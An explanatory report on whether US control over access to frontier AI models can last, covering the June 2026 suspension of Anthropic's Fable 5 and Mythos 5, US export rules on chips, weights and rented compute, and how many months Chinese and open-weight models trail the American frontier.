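# Near-frontier AI outside the United States and the durability of US-controlled access

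## The claim and the terms it depends on

American companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and train them largely on American-designed chips. The US government can therefore decide, up to a point, who may use those models. But companies in other countries, especially China, keep releasing models some months later that are nearly as good. Analysts disagree about how much control this leaves the US government, and about what would happen if many states and groups had advanced AI.

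Two events in June 2026 sharpened the disagreement. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The next day Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave its paying subscribers a new model, GLM-5.2. On 16 June it put the model online for anyone to download, according to the programmer Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). On Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page, Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders". The US government lifted its order on 30 June.

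Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, treat GLM-5.2 as the market's response to the order and argue that denial cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. A model of that size takes far longer than a day to train, so the order cannot explain why GLM-5.2 exists, though it may explain how Z.ai advertised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the same month, went further, saying that the American lead was "real but shrinking" and that the capabilities that worried Western intelligence agencies could no longer be taken back. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, takes nearly the opposite view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She points out that Chinese models have trailed American ones on general measures throughout the past year, and she attributes much of the talk of China catching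 up to anxiety.

### Frontier and near-frontier models

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. A frontier model is one at or very near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because another developer has released a better one.

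A near-frontier model matches what the best models could do some months earlier, so the term is vague unless the number of months is given. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026, and the next-best downloadable models scored 44, as Willison reports. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb that uses the same index, matches GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gives a rough lag of 3.4 months. Lag here means the time between the first model to reach a level of performance and the first model from another group to reach it.

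A single number of this sort is incomplete, because the same model can be level with the frontier on one task and well behind on another. GLM-5.2 ranked second on a web development leaderboard when it came out, behind Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the GLM-5 team's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026) reports a score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though these are the developer's own figures.

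### Hosted and open-weight models

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 differ less in what they can do than in where they run. Fable 5 is a hosted, or "closed", model. Its weights stay on servers that Anthropic or a partner controls, which receive customers' requests and send back answers. Anthropic can therefore see what people ask for. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It can close one account or, as in June, every account within hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter the weights.

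GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, released as about 1.5 terabytes of files under a licence that permits almost any use. Z.ai's page explains how to run it on one's own machines and how to fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour). Z.ai cannot see what happens on those machines or recall the files, and anyone who has the files can train the safeguards out.

Few users own hardware that can run a model this large, and most pay a hosting company for each request. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through one marketplace in the week of its release, nearly all at $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and $4.40 per million sent back, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each company can monitor its own customers and turn them away, but it cannot stop them from going to one of the other eight or buying the hardware. Some control therefore remains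 with open weights, but it is divided among everyone who runs a copy.

### Why compute matters

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the usual unit at the frontier in 2026 as a cluster of 100,000 such chips, which costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Few organisations can pay for one, and a government that controls the sale of the chips has some say over which of those organisations can buy them. Running a model also takes compute, so a state may have the weights of an excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it to a whole civil service or to run thousands of copies at once.

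The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. How much protection that gives depends on two opposing trends. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They also cite work finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which means a developer needs around a third as much after a year. Staying at the frontier therefore costs more each year, while matching a level that another developer has already passed takes less compute. People who expect the American lead to last tend to stress the rising cost of frontier training, and those who expect it to shrink stress the falling compute needed to catch up.

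### Who builds the leading models in late 2026

In the United States the main developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, as reported by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start-up Moonshot AI, stood at 47. (Artificial Analysis has revised the index since the summer, so neither score is comparable with the 51 that GLM-5.2 got in June.)

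Chinese developers fall into two groups: large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Most of them publish the weights of their best models, which the leading American firms generally do not. This has brought them users around the world but little revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even so, they keep releasing new models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that both versions use the same base model and that all of the improvement came from later stages of training.

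A producer state is one whose own firms can train models at or near the frontier, and Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China. They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all of the top fifty models come from those two countries. Other countries do have AI products. In June 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra, which it advertised as free of the risk of export controls, but the product is an orchestrator that hands each task to one of several existing models, some of them American. Domyn, in Milan, announced an open model that is to cover all 24 official languages of the European Union. Singapore's national model and K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates both build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Such projects give a country something it can run under its own control, but its next big improvement still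 has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

The case against lasting American control has five premises and two intermediate conclusions.

1. Near-frontier models appear outside the United States within months of the American models they match.
2. Restricting access to a model excludes only those people who have no adequate substitute.
3. The American lead rests on conditions that can change.

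Hence US control over any given capability is short-lived.

4. The substitutes are in the hands of parties that cannot shut one another out.

Hence diffusion is multipolar: advanced capability spreads to several states or groups, none of which can keep it from the rest.

5. Multipolar diffusion alters the balance between attack and defence in computer networks.

Premise 1 is empirical. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, and 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's. But the argument needs the pattern to hold for future models too, and past gaps are only a guide to future ones. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Ahmed's analysis from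 November suggests that the gap may instead widen, to as much as nine months.

Premise 2 is conceptual and true almost by definition. An adequate substitute is another model good enough for the user's task, even if it is worse overall, so someone who has one can still do the task. The substitute can come from any country. Anthropic objected to the June order partly on the ground that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. The empirical question is who has a substitute, and for which tasks. In the summer of 2026, a company that wanted help with its website had several, but an attacker who wanted a model to write working exploits for a modern browser engine had weaker options. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 such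 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

Premise 3 is partly conceptual and partly factual. It distinguishes structural control, which would survive a change in the parties' policies and choices within the period considered, from contingent control, which lasts only while particular choices hold, such as strict enforcement in Washington or restraint by a rival. Which kind the United States has is a factual question. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) contends that new algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Qian replies, in effect, that advanced chips and memory are still the binding constraint on Chinese developers and that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for them. The two positions are compatible, since a shortage can be severe now and still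 be temporary.

Conditions could also change in Washington's favour. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month gap partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. So premise 3 supports the first conclusion only if the likely changes would shorten the American lead, or at least not lengthen it by much.

That conclusion also concerns only durability, meaning how long a US decision about who may use a capability continues to determine who has it. The United States could lose control of every capability after half a year and still, on any given day, be alone in holding the newest one. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly observe that a determined state can always build last year's model, which by definition lags behind the systems its adversaries may field. The value of a few months' lead then depends on what its holder can do in that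 time, for instance how many software flaws selected defenders can repair before attackers get a comparable model.

Part of premise 4 is also conceptual. It follows from what an open-weight model is that no government can take back the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says one attraction of open models for foreign customers is that no country can suddenly ban their use. The empirical part is whether developers will keep publishing models this strong. Beijing could license or lock down a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, and ChinaTalk treats that choice as undecided. In July there were also reports that Washington was considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. If the strongest Chinese models were available only as hosted services, the United States and China could each cut off everyone else's access to their models,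 which is very different from the second conclusion.

Some writers want that conclusion to be true. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, in Sydney, argues that countries which cannot compete at the frontier should work for "power dilution", because the June shutdown showed that a foreign government can withdraw a model on a whim. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that the same experience will push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Both describe why a country would seek a second source, which is a separate question from whether it could keep that source up to date. For Singapore or the Emirates, that depends on what Alibaba publishes next.

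Premise 5 is empirical, and the first four premises do not settle it. The offence–defence balance between two given parties is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing it. A single change in who holds which models can therefore favour the attacker in one pair and the defender in another. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on work by the scholar Rebecca Slayton, broadly expect such a split, in which well-resourced defenders may gain from advanced models while organisations with old systems and few staff fall further behind their attackers.

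## How the United States controls access to frontier models

A company in Toronto or Beijing that wants the abilities of an American frontier model can try to buy chips and train a similar model, rent chips in someone else's data centre, obtain a copy of the weights, or pay to use the hosted service. Since January 2025 the US government has moved to restrict all four routes, and the developer can also decide on its own to refuse a customer. The routes differ in who decides to restrict access, on what authority, and how soon the customer notices.

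### Where the government or a developer can cut access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides who may buy advanced chips, acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Refusing a licence stops the next shipment, but the buyer can keep using the chips it already has and may not be affected until it needs a bigger cluster.

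Chinese companies barred by the chip rules from importing the best chips could still rent time on them in third countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies from China or the other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than one per cent of the number of chips in a frontier training cluster.

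The new rule also covers existing chips, however long ago they were made. A data centre operator needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The requirement also applies when a customer from a neutral country rents the capacity and then trains a model for a Chinese firm, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators who already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Cutting off existing rentals therefore takes months, though this is still faster than waiting for a buyer's chips to become obsolete.

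Control over model weights depends on acting before the first copy leaves. In practice, the developer decides whether to release a copy, because US export regulations have contained no specific control on weights since November 2026.

A hosted service is much quicker to cut off, both for the developer and for a government that can give the developer orders. The US government's legal authority to order a cutoff is disputed, but it ordered one in June 2026 and the developer obeyed within hours.

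Finally, a developer can restrict who gets access to a model from the start. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar one called Daybreak. Neither a company's choice of customers nor informal government pressure on that choice requires a statute. A newsletter essay from May, *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 120. Officials reportedly worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The essay found no law behind the objection, only Anthropic's interest in staying on good terms with the White House.

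### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first attempt to put chips and weights under one worldwide system, and it sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, among them Japan, Germany and Australia, could receive advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not use the rule's exceptions. All other countries fell into a middle group, and for most of them BIS set a national quota on the total computing power that American suppliers could send. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls this unprecedented.

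The rule also created the first export control on model weights, under the classification number 4E091. It applied to closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic), a level that BIS believed no existing model had reached. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume against granting one outside the favoured countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). An exception allowed transfers to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, as Thompson Hine notes. Weights that a foreign developer produced on American-controlled chips also came under US jurisdiction.

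BIS exempted open-weight models from the control, along with any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful open-weight model. If somebody had published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, although it was above the threshold. BIS had in effect accepted that withholding a model is pointless once an adequate substitute is free to download. But it judged substitutes by training compute, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods improve. A closed model could therefore have needed a licence even if an open model trained with far less compute matched it.

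The framework was never tested in practice. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often date the rescission to that announcement. The November 2026 rule on rented computing removed the country groups, the control on weights and the extension of that control to models trained abroad.

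Even fully in force, the framework would not have stopped foreigners from using ChatGPT or Claude. It controlled model weights, which customers of a hosted service never receive.

### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to submit their strongest models for government testing 30 days before general release. Participation was voluntary, and lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 12 June the government took much more forceful action.

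On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. He wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026).

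The reason for the letter is less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic, however, said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

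The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. In export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered Indian engineers in Seattle as well as users in Delhi, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Many users worked for corporate customers whose staff lists it would have had no reason to hold. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality.

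Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 therefore returned first despite its weaker safeguards, which makes sense if officials were relying on vetted customers more than on the safeguards.

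On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the order altogether. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for deemed exports. The next day Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide, but customers outside the United States still had to be on a list to use Mythos 5, the stronger model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more organisations, including some abroad.

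Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that the order was not just part of that dispute. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to inform a particular company that it needs a licence where an item might otherwise reach military intelligence users in listed countries. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, can take effect at once, so the department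 could act on a Friday evening without first writing a general rule.

Both provisions presuppose that the company is exporting something the regulations cover. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some product. A drawing of a turbine blade qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to make the blade. Lutnick did not identify any product for which Fable or Mythos is necessary in this way. (The word "models" does appear in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.)

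It is also unclear whether anything crossed a border. When someone in Lyon sends a question to a hosted model, the weights stay on the server and only text comes back. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

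A third difficulty is that the order covered every foreign person, although Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in particular countries. The risk that a Chinese agency might get hold of Mythos is a stronger reason to keep it from that agency and its likely intermediaries than from a Canadian paralegal, unless officials think that nobody can tell them apart online. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it went beyond what the statute allows.

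The government has an arguable case. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the stated fear a factual basis, and it offers a narrower reading in which BIS was concerned with dangerous outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. On that reading, providing a foreign user with a working exploit through a model is more like an exporter's engineer sending a file than like offering ordinary cloud software. But this reading fits poorly with the order, which covered all use of the two models, including drafting contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the target as "the mere usage" of the models.

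The order was withdrawn soon after Legion LegalTech sued, so a court may not properly test the theory until there is another order. The department has not become more cautious, and its November rule on rented computing also treats a remote service as something BIS can license. WilmerHale makes the same objection to this rule, that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act and then acted although the bill had not passed.

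### The rules since July

After the order's withdrawal, the administration went on to develop the testing scheme that Trump had ordered on 2 June. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, a final version was close at the end of July, but it was unclear which models it would cover or whether companies could really refuse. A week later the White House reportedly had no plans to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the scheme prevents American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

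CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun telling companies which organisations could have their newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two products in one evening may treat a government request as an instruction.

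American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). The exemption seems odd, since these are the only models that nobody can withdraw after release. It may do little harm in practice as long as the leading American developers keep their strongest models closed.

At the end of 2026, foreign customers who want chips or rented computing can therefore read a published rule with a numerical threshold and apply for a licence. Their access to hosted models depends instead on an unpublished framework, on what the developer and the White House agree, and on whether another letter is issued.

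### Three meanings of durability

People who argue about whether American control will last may be talking about different things. They may be asking whether the government will keep the legal power to restrict access, whether it can keep using that power without unacceptable political and commercial consequences, or whether a restriction, while it lasts, keeps the capability from the people it targets. A government could have an unchallenged legal power but never use it for fear of the consequences, or it could use that power freely against people who have already found a substitute.

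The June order clearly demonstrated the government's legal power over access. Anthropic took two models out of use worldwide on the day it received the letter, even though it publicly called the order a misunderstanding. Lutnick later withdrew the order based on a new risk assessment, which leaves the department free to reach a different assessment next time. Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle, and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. A court could still find that current statutes do not authorize such orders, but the government has kept the power in practice and has since broadened its claims.

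Anthropic said that the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Opposition came quickly, and Combs (2026) reported it before the end of the month in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026), the strategist Jake Sotiriadis notes that shares in Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, rose by as much as 48 per cent. He argues that governments turn to suppliers outside American control when access looks revocable.

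The official explanation for the retreat was about risk, and there is little public evidence on whether these consequences forced it. The government's later conduct is more informative. It has moved towards influencing who gets a model before release, which is much easier politically because customers who never had access do not suddenly lose it or have broken products to complain about. A shutdown like the one in June may be hard to repeat often, but restrictions before release could continue for years.

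The claim that US control is short-lived is about exclusion, and the episode provides very little evidence about that. The order lasted only 18 days, and Chinese models lag American ones by several months, so nobody had time to catch up. GLM-5.2, already trained when the order came, was probably good enough for ordinary office work but did not match the models that Anthropic had switched off. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed officials, the order did not keep even that ability from foreigners, because they could still use GPT-5.5.

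Mythos is a better test because Anthropic kept its most capable version from the general public from April until at least July. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* compares Mythos with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in the same month. It says that restricting Mythos would buy time if Mythos were ten times better than V4-Pro at finding vulnerabilities, but would be mostly symbolic if it were only one and a half times better. As of May, nobody had published a direct comparison of the two.

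## How far models built elsewhere trail the frontier

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it described the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then less than three months old. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and close to GPT-5. Withholding a model like GPT-5.4 keeps its abilities from other countries for a couple of months if DeepSeek was right, or for most of a year if CAISI was.

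DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. But even people who agree on the tests can disagree about the size of the gap, because some measure it in time, some in test points and some in money.

### Months, points and prices

The lag is the time models built elsewhere take to match the frontier. The score gap is the difference in points between two models on a given date, and the cost difference is what users save by choosing the cheaper of two equally capable models. Customers choosing between two models today see only the scores and prices, but a government that withholds a model cares most about the lag, since that is roughly how long the people it excludes will have to wait for a comparable one.

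How many points a developer trails by depends on how many months it is behind and how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a developer seven months behind trails by about 8 points (14 × 7/12).

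The lag represented by an 8-point gap depends on how fast models are improving. Models without the reasoning step improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is 16 months. If the frontier sped up to 20 points a year, 8 points would be less than five months. The lag can therefore shorten even if the follower gets no closer in points, and a follower that stays exactly seven months behind will lose ground in points whenever progress speeds up.

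These lags measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. In July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at about five months. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, until March 2027. That is 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The forward-looking gap determines how long a new restriction will work, but the estimate is a forecast that depends on the trends continuing.

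List prices are an imperfect guide to how models compare on cost. GLM-5.2 is priced lower than GPT-5.5, but it is also a weaker model, so the gap doesn't show the difference in cost for the same performance. V4-Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini are a fairer comparison because their ECI scores are almost the same (149.2 and 149.3), and CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper in five of seven tests. Even when two models are equally capable, the one with the lower list price can cost more to use, because companies charge by the token and some models use more tokens to solve the same problem. According to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, generally reasons less efficiently than its American rivals.

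Customers may choose a model because it is cheaper, even if it is no closer to the frontier. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Hardware costs also matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

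### Why a percentage can shrink while the lag does not

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October its figure was 3%. That figure is based on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and a model from Anthropic scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

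A percentage like this tends to fall as both models approach the top of a test. Statisticians often model a test score with an S-shaped curve, and Epoch's index uses the same idea:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and a is how sharply scores respond to capability. Suppose that a is 0.1, that the leader's capability rises by 14 points a year, and that the follower is always 8 points, or seven months, behind. When the leader scores 50%, the follower scores 31%. A year later they score 80% and 65%, and after another year 94% and 88%. The follower's shortfall, as a share of the leader's score, falls from 38% to 20% to 7%, even though the follower remains seven months behind.

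This effect probably explains only part of Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. A top score of 83 leaves some room for higher scores, and in the example a leader with that score would still be about 17% ahead. DeepSeek seems to have come close to Anthropic on LiveBench's tasks, but V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

Percentages from different tests cannot be joined into one trend. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model just 2.7% ahead as of March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9%, but this does not mean the gap had tripled since March. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model at the end of March was nine points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, or nearly eight months at the usual rate of progress.

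### The estimates in months

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to around the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the most recent American record-holder it matched, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so the average includes the waiting time between releases.

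The measured lag depends heavily on which US model it is counted from. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, which R1 beat on Epoch's index, and one month after o1, which beat R1. The lag was therefore about four months at o1-mini's level of capability and one month at R1's. Both figures are correct, and commentators who wanted to show that China had caught up could quote the shorter one.

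Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points). At 14 points a year, 8 points should equal nearly seven months. The time gap is shorter mostly because Epoch used a lenient rule for catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average rose to six months. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the four-month figure and the earlier seven-month figure for Chinese models largely describe the same companies. Much of the difference comes from their different rules and periods.

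The table uses Epoch's published scores for a simpler calculation of how long it took a Chinese model to match or beat each American record set since the first reasoning models. It ignores the margins of error.

| American record-holder | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
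| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
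| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

The average is six and a half months, the same as the figure 80,000 Hours gives. The lags since GPT-5 are a little shorter than those for o3, but that may be only because the table leaves out records that no Chinese model had yet matched. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, was still ahead of every Chinese model at the beginning of August, so its lag will be at least five months and could be much longer. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points either way. Kimi K3 would not have reached GPT-5.2 Pro if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro after little more than four months if it were at the top.

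CAISI's result for V4-Pro fits these scores well. Epoch, which is independent of the government, also puts V4-Pro just below GPT-5, so the political agenda that The Decoder suspects CAISI of having probably doesn't explain the result. CAISI's treatment of V4-Pro as the best Chinese model is less well supported. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4-Pro, and Epoch scores it almost two points higher. CAISI's claim that the gap was widening that spring also has little support, since the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly steady.

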